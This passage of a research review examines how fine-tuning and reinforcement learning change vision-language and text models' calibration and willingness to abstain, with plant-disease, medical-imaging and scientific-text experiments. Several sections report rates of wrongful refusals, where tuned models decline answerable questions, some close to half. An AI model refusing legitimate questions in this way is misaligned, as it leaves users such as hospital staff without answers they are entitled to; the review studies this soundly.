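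The largest loss was on AgroVG, a separate agricultural benchmark with 199 queries about absent targets. The 2-billion-parameter model handled 67.3% of them correctly before fine-tuning and 1.0% after fine-tuning only on images that contained the named target. Sampling error with 199 queries is 6 or 7 percentage points either way, far too little to explain the drop. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 88.9% to 14.1%, even though its training set included healthy plants with an empty list as the desired answer. In three runs with that kind of training set, the 2-billion-parameter model got better at finding targets that were present, by 3.7 to 5.4 percentage points, and worse at recognising absent ones.

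On the researchers' own test set, the 2-billion-parameter model returned an empty list for only 1.2% of healthy plants before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could hardly make it abstain less. The same model can therefore look fairly good or very poor at abstaining before fine-tuning, depending on the benchmark and its prompt.

The training may have caused some of the losses by making it unnecessary to check the image. In the first set of examples, the instruction always named a disease that was present and the desired answer repeated the name, so the model could lower its training loss by copying the name. When the researchers then asked it to choose the disease from four names, its accuracy was 29.2%, close to the 25% expected by chance and well below the 51.7% it had scored before tuning. When it did answer with one of the four names, it chose the first 88.8% of the time. The researchers rewrote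 half of the examples so that the model had to pick the disease from four names, without changing the images or boxes. Accuracy rose to 72.7%, but the model still returned an empty list, the correct answer for a healthy plant, for only 0.2% of healthy plants.

Adding examples with an empty list as the target changed that. The next table shows the share of queries where the 2-billion-parameter model returned an empty list. In the last column, every empty list is an error.

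| Empty-list examples in training | Healthy plant | Diseased plant, wrong name | Diseased plant, right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Healthy plants, 12% of the data | 95.0% | 30.2% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus 2.9% wrong names | 97.0% | 52.1% | 10.4% |
| The same, plus 10.6% wrong names | 95.8% | 62.0% | 15.7% |

The effect of the healthy plants was consistent. Three training runs averaged 94.1% on healthy plants, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and halving the share of healthy examples to 6% still gave 93.3%. Gemma 4 E4B, a model from another family, rose from 0% to 94.7% with the same kind of data. But the skill carried over poorly to wrong names, especially plausible ones. On 496 images for which the researchers could pick another disease of the same crop, the model rejected that name 25.4% of the time and a random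 name 36.7% of the time.

The wrong-name examples helped less than the table suggests. Alshehhi and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well the probability of an empty list ranked wrong-name queries above right-name ones. It was 0.67 with no empty-list training, 0.82 with healthy plants, and between 0.83 and 0.85 once they added wrong names. Most of the extra rejections therefore came from the model returning empty lists more often for any query, which is why it also rejected more right names. The model did learn something about plausible names, for which AUROC rose from 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.87. AUROC did not rise on field photographs from two sources that supplied few of the training examples.

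A similar pattern appeared when the researchers left one data source out of training and tested the model on it. The model rejected more wrong names from the unfamiliar source than a model that had trained on it (39.1% against 30.1%), but it also rejected more correct ones (12.2% against 4.4%). Its AUROC was 0.73, barely above the untuned model's 0.71, so fine-tuning hardly improved its ability to tell correct names from wrong ones on unfamiliar images.

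Some of the test labels are doubtful. A plant pathologist checked a sample and agreed in only 82% of cases that the "wrong" disease was not visible, so the model may have been right to accept some of the names labelled wrong. The main differences between training sets stayed in the same direction when the researchers counted only images that the pathologist had confirmed.

A model fine-tuned on medical images similarly lost a behaviour because its training targets left it out. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) fine-tuned the model on questions and answers from SLAKE, a set of medical images. Its answers improved sharply, but when the prompt also asked for a box around the evidence, it produced none in 418 attempts. Including a modest number of boxes in the training set preserved both skills. The loss is not always complete. In Zhang's *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired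 Correct Answers* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B still abstained correctly on 54.6% of unanswerable questions after three passes over 677 answerable ones, although every question listed a "none of the above" option that was never correct in training.

### Confidence rises, but calibration can go either way

The plant experiments did not measure ECE, so some of the evidence on calibration comes from general models. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5 before and after the training stage that teaches them to answer questions about images. Accuracy and mean confidence both rose on various datasets, while ECE fell more often than it rose.

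Fine-tuning increases overconfidence only when confidence rises by more than accuracy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and mean confidence rises from 55% to 70%. The model is more confident than before, but its overconfidence has shrunk from 15 points to 10. Overconfidence is more likely to grow when the starting model already answers well and has little accuracy to gain. LLaVA was not such a model before its question-answering stage, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when a hospital tunes a finished general model on its own scans.

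The training objective also matters. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on medical questions with a loss that included a term similar to the Brier score for the model's stated confidence. Their method cut calibration error by 60% or more and preserved accuracy, so fine-tuning does not have to damage calibration. However, the training was designed to improve calibration, so the result does not show what happens when the only targets are answers.

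In several other medical experiments, researchers measured only accuracy, and the averages hide losses. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tuned three models on radiology scans and raised their average accuracy by 19.5 to 22.5 points. For one of them, Lingshu-7B, accuracy rose by 27.3 points on one type of closed question about disease but fell by 13.5 on another type. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) reports that many of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's individual answers to medical questions changed after fine-tuning, with an uncertain net gain. Even if average accuracy stayed the same, a clinician who had learned which of the old model's answers to trust would have to learn this again for the new one.

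*InspectorGPT* (2026) reports a related problem in industrial inspection, where some models tuned to reason about defects became worse than their base models at telling defective items from normal ones. The reported scores measure the quality of the models' verdicts, not their confidence in them.

### Training answers that the model could not have known

The text-only experiments focus more closely on the content of the training answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer factual questions without reference material, and found that training on facts unknown to the base model increased hallucination. Kang and colleagues (2024) varied the replies that a model learned to give to unfamiliar training examples. They proposed that the model would fall back on the same kind of reply when it later met an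 unfamiliar question, so a model trained to give detailed answers about things it does not know would keep doing so, while one trained to say "I don't know" would say that instead.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tests the first effect on ordinary instruction data. The researchers split the desired answers in a training set into single factual claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, already knew each one. Another model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. The researchers then built three training sets, one that kept all the known claims, one with equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and one with only the unknown claims. Each set had 1,777 examples with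 substantive answers and 302 with refusals.

They tested the tuned models on descriptions of 500 varied entities and biographies of 500 people. "Supported" in the table is the share of factual claims that a search for evidence confirmed, excluding refusals.

| Known claims in training | Entities: refusals | Entities: supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
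| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, so missing abstention targets cannot explain the jump from 4 refused biographies to 214. A better explanation may be that when all substantive answers use known facts, the training set teaches a consistent rule of answering when the facts are known and refusing when they are not. When the substantive answers use only unknown facts, refusal no longer goes with a lack of knowledge, and the model has no such rule to learn. Kang and colleagues' idea supports this explanation.

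The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. The model that refused 214 biographies probably left out many of the difficult people, which would raise the supported share of its remaining claims. It also produced fewer supported claims about people, 2,679 against 4,268 for the model trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims. Nearly all of the change occurred between 50% and 100% known claims, so a modest share of unknown facts in the training set might have much the same effect as a full set of them, but three settings are too few to show where the change begins. The answers also varied in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first set to 12.6 in the third, and the experiment used only one base model and one dataset.

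Becker and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with their full method, which removes unknown claims from the training answers and sometimes replaces an answer with a refusal. They used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their figures make it possible to work out how often each model wrongly refused:

| Why the question is unanswerable | Correct refusals: ordinary → full method | Wrongful refusals: ordinary → full method |
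|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Much of the apparent improvement is a general increase in refusals. The gap between correct and wrongful refusals widened by about 5 to 8 points for the two kinds of invented term and narrowed by about 4 for false premises. Some of the wrongful refusals may have prevented wrong answers, but hospital staff would still notice if a model declined nearly half of the questions it could in principle answer.

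Later work also disputes the cause. Becker and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues (2026), who attribute hallucinations after fine-tuning to interference with facts the model already had. Removing unknown facts from the training answers could help under either account. None of these text experiments includes the visual equivalent of an unknown fact, such as a reported lesion too faint for the model's image encoder to detect.

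### Reinforcement learning and the reward for answering

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test of whether scoring discourages abstention. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model generates several answers to each question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Alshehhi and colleagues took their plant model trained with healthy examples and gave one version further supervised fine-tuning and another GRPO, using the same 18,750 prompts and image size for both. Before this stage, the model rejected 30.2% of wrong disease names. Across three runs of each method, it rejected between 31.9% and 36.5% after supervised fine-tuning and between 8.1% and 19.6% after GRPO. AUROC for telling wrong names from right ones stayed at about 0.83 in the supervised runs but fell to between 0.72 and 0.78 under GRPO. After GRPO, the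 model therefore not only rejected fewer wrong names but was also worse at distinguishing them from right ones.

The reward gave credit for a non-empty answer on every diseased plant, and no prompt contained a wrong name, so the theory of scoring predicts this result. However, GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in more than its grading, so isolating the effect of the reward would take two GRPO runs that differ only in the credit they give for a correct abstention. Compared with further supervised training, GRPO improved box accuracy by only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it lowered correct rejection of healthy plants by 6 points.

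Evidence on confidence comes from Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, with a reward that depended on the right final answer. To track uncertainty they computed the entropy of the probabilities $p_k$ that the model gave to the answer letters:

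$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If the model gives one letter a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, the entropy $H$ is 0.94. If it gives one letter 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, $H$ is 0.17. Entropy fell steadily in every run as accuracy rose. But Zhao and colleagues report this trend for correct answers, where greater confidence is justified. To show overconfidence, they would need the same curve for wrong answers. They also found that the random seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data, which is a good reason to distrust any single run.

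Five other models, all reinforcement-tuned from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were given an extra "I'm not sure" option. Average use of the option ranged from 0.6% for Vision-R1 to 8.1% for ViGoRL-Spatial, so the training recipe can make more than a tenfold difference. There is no figure for the original model. The questions were ordinary ones with right answers, so low use of the option is not necessarily a failure.

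In the text-only *AbstentionBench*, interventions to improve reasoning worsened abstention. More accurate models abstained better on mathematical problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training data ended. Zhao and colleagues also point to *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), which links rewards for correct final answers to more frequent hallucination.

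Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers does not always make a model less willing to abstain. Becker and colleagues found a counterexample in OLMo 3, a text-only model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies. It refused 200 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of claims that were supported rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. The effect probably depends on the details of the reward and the data.

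### Fine-tuned CLIP on trained and new classes

CLIP matches images with short descriptions, so it can handle classes absent from the fine-tuning data if given a description of each. Many developers adapt it by prompt tuning, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a few vectors that take the place of words in the descriptions.

CLIP's confidence in a class rises when the image is more similar to that class's description than to the others by a wider gap, just as it rises with a wider logit margin. If tuning spreads the descriptions further apart, these gaps will tend to widen. On the trained classes, accuracy usually rises too, so the extra confidence may be justified. On new classes, there is no such reason for accuracy to rise, so the model is likely to become overconfident. A method that holds the descriptions close to their original positions should instead make the model underconfident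 on the trained classes, because accuracy there rises and confidence does not keep up.

*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) also connects calibration with the spread of the descriptions. The researchers added a training penalty based on classes outside the fine-tuning data. They also tested a version for methods that adapt the image side of CLIP, using images from the half of the ImageNet classes that differ most from the training classes. Across four datasets, this version reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on new classes. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the reduction alone doesn't confirm that the models had been overconfident.

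These results apply only loosely to vision-language models that write answers, because CLIP divides its probability among a fixed list of classes and cannot abstain. The questions it faces are answerable even when the class is unfamiliar.

### Comparisons still to make

The amount of training data is the least explored factor. Alshehhi and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B on a fifth of their examples and Qwen3-VL on all of them, and the two models rejected healthy plants at about the same rate. Because the models differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. Becker and colleagues found that the share of supported claims in biographies was about the same after training on a small instruction set as on a much larger one, with almost no refusals in either case, but the two sets also differed in content.

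The plant experiments also do not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, because every supervised version used the same LoRA settings. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* reports that training a broader part of the model lowered accuracy on medical images, but the researchers did not measure calibration or abstention. Tomihari and Sato found that full fine-tuning gave the larger ECE on one task, but their model was a small text classifier.

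Studies of the share of abstention examples have a different weakness, because the number of examples changes with the share. At 12%, a training set of 1,000 examples contains 120 abstentions and one of 600,000 contains 72,000. If 120 are enough to teach a model to abstain, hospitals with small datasets have an easy remedy, but experiments on one large dataset cannot establish that. The lowest nonzero share of healthy plants that Alshehhi and colleagues tried, 6%, worked almost as well as 12%. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the effect of training data on abstention as underexplored, and compares deleting, reweighting and rewriting individual text examples as ways to study it.

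To separate these factors, an experiment could fine-tune one general model on three dataset sizes, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and with abstention examples making up 0%, 1%, 5% or 15% of the training data. Three random seeds for each combination would bring the total to 72 training runs. The test would need a fixed prompt, answerable and unanswerable questions from both inside and outside the training field, and separate confidence scores for right and wrong answers. Testing copies of each model saved at several points in training would also show whether abstentions disappear in the first steps, as expected under the missing-target explanation, or whether the damage comes later with overfitting.

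## Comparisons of released specialist and general models

Researchers often study specialist models by giving the same test to models that other teams have released. This takes far less computing than fine-tuning dozens of copies, and it covers models that a hospital might install. However, these models differ in more than their specialist training.

### Stated confidence on medical questions

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper by Du, Wang and colleagues, reports the most direct test of calibration. The test used 1,179 closed questions, such as whether a picture shows the liver, from the test sets of three medical collections. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence out of 10. LLaVA-Med and MedVLM-R1 are medical models, while LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo are general models. LLaVA-Med's training used supervised fine-tuning on biomedical images and text,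 and MedVLM-R1's used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier.

The table shows the average ECE over the three collections, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Plain request | Several guesses, each with a probability | After questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med (medical, supervised) | 44.28% (0.49) | 42.65% (0.50) | 26.22% (0.55) |
| LLaVA-NeXT (general) | 32.70% (0.56) | 32.79% (0.52) | 18.07% (0.57) |
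| Molmo (general) | 27.68% (0.52) | 39.68% (0.47) | 19.75% (0.55) |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical, reinforcement learning) | 25.62% (0.50) | 19.64% (0.61) | 14.48% (0.59) |

Under the plain request, LLaVA-Med had by far the largest error, and Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on specialist data may impair calibration. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the smallest error. Supervised training might be worse for calibration than reinforcement learning, but with only one medical model trained each way, any other difference between the two models could equally explain the result.

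AUROC under the plain request was close to chance for all four models, so their stated confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. In that case, ECE mostly reflects the gap between a model's usual stated confidence and its accuracy. For example, two models that state 9 out of 10 for every answer would have ECEs of 30% and 40% if their accuracies were 60% and 50%. Du and colleagues report no accuracy in their results, so lower accuracy could explain some or all of the nearly 12 points by which LLaVA-Med's ECE exceeds LLaVA-NeXT's. MedVLM-R1's low ECE could likewise come from higher accuracy or lower stated confidence.

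LLaVA-Med may have been unable to state a useful confidence. Du and colleagues also asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and took the highest probability as the confidence. With this method, LLaVA-Med's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on all three collections, the value that results when every answer has the same confidence. The model's accuracy was between 56% and 58% if that confidence was 10 out of 10, or between 46% and 48% if it was 9 out of 10.

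The form of the prompt affected the general models too. Molmo's ECE rose by 12 points when it had to give several guesses. With that prompt, its ECE on SLAKE, one of the three datasets, was 48.71%, compared with 41.69% for LLaVA-Med. A researcher who used only that prompt and dataset would have found the general model worse calibrated.

The last column of the table comes from a method that Du and colleagues modelled on police interviews. The opening prompt warns the model that it will be punished for a wrong answer given with high confidence. A second message tells the model that its answer seems wrong, asks it to explain the answer, or does both. A text-only model, Llama 3 8B, then reads the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the reply, and sets a new confidence without seeing the image. The table gives results for the warning followed by a challenge, which worked best overall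 of the six combinations they tried. They compared the combinations on the same three collections, so the best one may do somewhat worse on new questions.

Questioning cut LLaVA-Med's ECE by 41% but raised its AUROC only from 0.49 to 0.55. Much of the reduction in ECE could therefore come from lower confidence on all answers, which would do little to help a clinician decide which ones to recheck.

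### Refusals that depend on four words

Released models also differ in how often they decline to answer. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, and LLaVA v1.6 with LLaVA-Med v1.5. The LLaVA pair is the same one that Du and colleagues tested, since LLaVA v1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT.

Each model was tested on 100 images for each of four tasks: detecting brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and invasive breast cancer. Half of the images showed the disease. The researchers asked about each image in six ways, with and without the instruction "Answer in one word". GPT-5.1 sorted the 19,200 replies into correct, incorrect and refused. The averages over all tasks and phrasings are as follows.

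| Model | One word: correct | One word: incorrect | One word: refused | Free reply: correct | Free reply: incorrect | Free reply: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45% | 34% | 22% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| MedGemma | 68% | 32% | 1% | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| LLaVA | 58% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 11% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Med | 52% | 48% | 0% | 47% | 42% | 11% |

When the models could reply freely, LLaVA-Med refused far less often than LLaVA, which fits the theory that training on answered questions removes abstentions. However, MedGemma refused nearly twice as often as Gemma. When replies were limited to one word, MedGemma refused less often than Gemma, and neither LLaVA nor LLaVA-Med refused at all.

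For one question, the refusal rates of Gemma and MedGemma depended heavily on whether the prompt asked for a one-word reply. When asked "Does this image contain pneumonia?" with no limit on the reply, Gemma answered for all 100 X-rays and MedGemma refused all 100. When the prompt also asked for one word, Gemma refused 84 times and MedGemma once. A researcher who tested only one of these prompts would report a very large effect of medical training on refusal, but its direction would depend on the prompt.

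On average in the one-word setting, MedGemma had 21 percentage points fewer refusals than Gemma, 23 points more correct answers and slightly fewer incorrect ones. But some questions were less favourable to MedGemma. On the one-word pneumonia question, Gemma gave 15 right answers and 1 wrong one, while MedGemma gave 72 right and 27 wrong. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses $w$ points, Gemma scores $15 - w$ and MedGemma $72 - 27w$. These scores are equal at $w \approx 2.2$, so a hospital that considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good would do better on this question with the general model, Gemma, because it refuses more often.

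In the one-word setting, LLaVA-Med got exactly 50 of the 100 pneumonia images right under each of the six phrasings. Its other scores indicate that it gave every X-ray the same verdict, with the phrasing determining whether that was "pneumonia" or "normal". A low refusal rate in such a model does not show how well it judged the image.

McLaughlin and colleagues did not collect confidence scores or ask unanswerable questions. Every image had a correct label, so their refusal rates correspond to the wrongful-abstention rate and do not show which model would be better at declining a question about a missing organ. The refusal counts also include replies too vague for the judge to classify and safety refusals, which they describe as common when they dropped the one-word instruction.

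### Medical image classifiers on images from elsewhere

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of CLIP-type image classifiers. It tested four general versions of CLIP and four medical models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. It applied prompt tuning to every model with 16 images per class, then measured ECE on images from the source used for tuning and from other sources. Because the final tuning step was the same for every model, the comparison concerns their earlier, large-scale training.

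They conclude that the medical models generally have lower ECE. The detailed results for retinal photographs, where general and medical models of the same type can be compared, support only a small difference:

| Model | Earlier training | Accuracy, same source | ECE, same source | Accuracy, other sources | ECE, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | General | 68.1% | 3.9% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
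| PLIP | Pathology | 68.1% | 3.4% | 55.4% | 12.8% |
| QuiltNet | Pathology | 66.5% | 3.5% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| BioMedCLIP | Broad biomedical | 67.5% | 3.9% | 59.5% | 15.1% |
| MedCLIP | Radiology | 59.8% | 6.7% | 52.7% | 24.0% |

On the same source, PLIP's advantage over CLIP is half a percentage point, which is about how much each model's ECE varied between runs with different random seeds. Specialist knowledge would also be an odd explanation for PLIP's result, because PLIP specializes in pathology and the test used photographs of the eye.

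MedCLIP was poorly calibrated even in its own field, chest X-rays, where its ECE was 24.0%, compared with 7.8% for BioMedCLIP, a model trained on a far broader collection of biomedical images and text. On X-rays from another source, MedCLIP's accuracy rose from 66% to 79%, but its ECE also rose to 29.0%. Sharifdeen and colleagues infer that the scale and coverage of medical training matter, as well as its subject.

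Testing on other sources affected calibration much more than the choice between general and medical models did. On retinal photographs, ECE roughly quadrupled for every model in the table except MedCLIP, whose ECE rose somewhat less. The calibration methods that worked best on the original source were also not reliably the best elsewhere. When Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the methods by ECE on the original source and again on each unfamiliar dataset, the average correlation between the rankings was −0.06.

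The direction of the error also varied, with underconfidence on retinal photographs but more overconfidence when PLIP and QuiltNet classified tissue slides. The benchmark does not include question answering, so these results do not apply directly to models such as LLaVA-Med.

### Scientific fine-tuning in text-only models

Better-matched pairs are available among text-only models, because several developers have released a scientific model with details of the general model they started from. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher et al., 2026) compares seven such pairs. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, then listed references for that paragraph.

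Across all pairs, the researchers found that scientific models assigned lower probabilities to their own words than general models did, but used slightly more assertive language. They interpreted this as confident prose hiding internal uncertainty. The difference in assertiveness was small, with medians of 4.84 for general models and 4.87 for scientific ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The probability results were also less uniform when the pairs were considered separately.

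The table gives median scores before and after scientific fine-tuning. "Token probability" is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a paragraph, calculated from the reported log probabilities. "Support" is a score from 0 to 1 for how many of the paragraph's claims a survey article on the topic backs up, with a penalty for short paragraphs.

| Scientific model | Token probability | Support |
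|---|---|---|
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| SciTulu 7B | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| S1-Base 8B | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.63 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.65 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.63 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.68 |

Token probability fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger pairs. In SciLitLLM 14B and S1-Base 32B, it rose while support fell, which would worry a user most. Seven pairs are too few to establish that size is the cause, but the opposite changes in the smaller and larger pairs are a reason to distrust the average across all seven.

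The measures are also weak evidence about calibration. The probability of a whole paragraph depends heavily on how predictable its phrasing is, and the researchers did not test whether higher probabilities went with correct claims. When human annotators checked a sample, their judgements hardly agreed with the support score beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The citation results are more dependable. An automatic check for whether references exist agreed with a manual check 90% of the time, and scientific fine-tuning lowered the citation score in every pair.

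In five pairs, the specialist model failed to supply references more often than its general counterpart. Across 2,500 concepts, the number with no reference rose from 1 for Qwen2.5-7B to 230 for SciLitLLM 7B, and from 3 for Qwen3-32B to 304 for S1-Base 32B. These counts include replies from which the software could not extract a citation, so some may be formatting failures. Still, they suggest that specialist fine-tuning does not always make a model more willing to answer. The only large decrease was from 1,223 for SciTulu 7B's base model to 91 for SciTulu 7B.

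Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out that the scientific models differ in training method, source texts and data proportions. OpenScholar's developers also designed it to work with retrieved papers. So even in pairs where the starting model is known, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the developer's choices.

### How much accuracy specialisation buys

A loss of calibration might be worth accepting if specialist models were much more accurate. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured that benefit across 18 models and 12 public datasets, using a statistical model that allows for some datasets being harder and some model families being stronger.

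On questions about medical images, specialist models used as released were 7 percentage points more accurate than general ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 12 points. For CLIP-type models that diagnose diseases, the specialists' AUROC was 0.04 higher, but the interval included zero. AUROC here measures how well the models separate diseased from healthy cases. *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, a 2025 benchmark, reports results more favourable to specialisation, with medical models often matching or beating larger general models, which matters to a hospital with limited hardware.

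The specialist models' advantage disappeared when Zhong and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the general models with LoRA on the training split of each dataset. On medical questions, the tuned models were 9 points more accurate than the released specialist models. This is evidence against relying on a released medical model but not against fine-tuning, since a general model tuned on medical questions is itself a specialist model. Zhong and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results do not show whether light tuning improves accuracy with a smaller increase in overconfidence.

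Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence unless confidence rises too, so a 7-point accuracy gain would make LLaVA-Med's high ECE more striking. But whether LLaVA-Med is more accurate depends on which version of LLaVA it is compared with. Zhong and colleagues compared it with the older LLaVA-1.5 and found one of the clearer specialist advantages. McLaughlin and colleagues compared it with the newer v1.6 and found LLaVA-Med 6 points less accurate in the one-word setting. The two tests used different questions, so the age of the general model may not be the only reason for the reversal.

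### What else differs between the models

The main pairs match in different respects, and the best-matched one has no calibration results:

| Medical and general model | What they share | What else differs | Measure of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 and LLaVA v1.6 | Mistral 7B language model | Model version and general training | Stated confidence and refusals |
| MedGemma and Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 4B language model | Image encoder; 5.0 against 4.3 billion parameters | Refusals |
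| PLIP and CLIP | Architecture and size | Source and amount of earlier training data | Class probabilities |
| Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image encoder, language model and size | Several stages of medical training | None |

The most serious problem with Du and colleagues' result is that LLaVA-Med uses an older version of the LLaVA design than the general model, LLaVA v1.6. The newer version has better visual dialogue and reasoning. If the upgrade also made the general model more accurate or better at following instructions, LLaVA-Med would look worse even if its medical training had done no harm. Molmo and MedVLM-R1 also differ in design and training, and neither is paired with a matched model.

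Model size is a smaller concern within most of these pairs, but it matters when a study averages over many models. For the scientific text models, an average over all sizes hid a rise in token probability among the larger ones.

Changing the prompt format reversed the order of Gemma and MedGemma on refusals, and of Molmo and LLaVA-Med on ECE for one collection. Using the same prompt for both models does not ensure a fair comparison, because the wording may resemble the training examples of only one of them. McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately used simpler prompts than those in the medical models' training data. This is a reasonable test of robustness, but it could put the medical models at a disadvantage.

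The ability to state a confidence at all is harder to classify. If medical fine-tuning made LLaVA-Med give the same confidence score for every answer, it harmed anyone who relies on that score. But this would be a loss of instruction-following, and the model's token probabilities, which Du and colleagues did not report, might still separate right answers from wrong ones.

Because the compared models differ in so many ways, the comparisons give only weak support to the claim that specialist fine-tuning causes overconfidence. All eight general models tested by Byun and colleagues were also overconfident on medical questions, so overconfidence in a medical model does not prove that its medical training caused it. The same caution applies to a test described in the next section, in which two biomedical models had the worst calibration of the twelve tested. The results on refusals are mixed. They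 show that released specialist models do not always refuse less, but they do not show that medical fine-tuning leaves abstention intact, because a difference in general training can hide an effect as easily as create one.

The comparisons show that the label "medical" does not guarantee that a model's confidence is reliable, so a hospital has to test the model with the hospital's own prompts and images. The controlled experiments on plant images are much stronger evidence about whether fine-tuning causes these problems, at least for abstention. Researchers could make a better comparison without any new training by giving Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same medical questions under several prompts and reporting each model's accuracy, token probabilities and stated confidence.

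## Tests in which no substantive option is correct

A multiple-choice test normally includes the right answer, so a model can do well by picking the least implausible option. In a clinic, a doctor who asks whether a scan shows one of three diseases may have left out the one the patient has. Researchers simulate this by deleting the right answer from a test question and adding a way to decline the remaining options, usually "none of the above" (NOTA). The next section covers misleading hints and negated options, which leave a right answer in the list. Most NOTA-style tests use released models, so, like the comparisons above, they cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning. They can show how models behave when the answer is missing, and whether specialist models do worse than general ones.

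### One question in three versions

Take an invented example, a chest X-ray that shows fluid around the lungs, with the question "What does this image show?"

| Option | Original | NOTA added | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
| B | Fluid around the lungs | Fluid around the lungs | None of the options is correct |
| C | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
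| D | Rib fracture | Rib fracture | Rib fracture |
| E | | None of the options is correct | |
| Right answer | B | B | B |

Accuracy on the original version reflects how well the model recognises the disease. Adding "none of the above" (NOTA) keeps the correct answer available, so a drop in accuracy is due to the extra option. Replacing the correct answer with NOTA keeps the image, the question and the number of options the same, but the model is now correct only if it rejects all three remaining diagnoses.

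Neither altered version means much alone. A model that always chose NOTA would score 0% with NOTA added and 100% with the answer replaced.

When the correct substantive option is removed, calibration requires confidence to fall only as far as accuracy does, which may be not at all. A radiologist who sees the fluid would be right to choose "none of the above" (NOTA) with near certainty.

### Twelve models on 1,680 medical questions

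*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language models on all three versions. Two were medical models (MedGemma with 4 and 27 billion parameters) and ten were general. The 1,680 questions had two to five options each and covered eight kinds of image, including CT, MRI, X-rays, tissue slides and skin photographs, with 210 questions per kind. Each model answered ten times at a temperature of 0.6 for each of up to four orderings of the options, and the majority answer counted.

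The researchers measured uncertainty in eight ways. Three use token probabilities, and the simplest of these is $-\log p$ for the chosen letter. Two measure disagreement among the samples, one as the share outside the majority answer and the other as the entropy of the split. Two more measure how widely the sampled replies scatter when converted to vectors, and the last is the entropy of the replies' probabilities. Several of these scores have no upper limit, so the researchers used 1,000 other questions to rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 before computing ECE. The level of ECE depends partly on this rescaling, so changes in ECE within one model are more reliable than differences between models.

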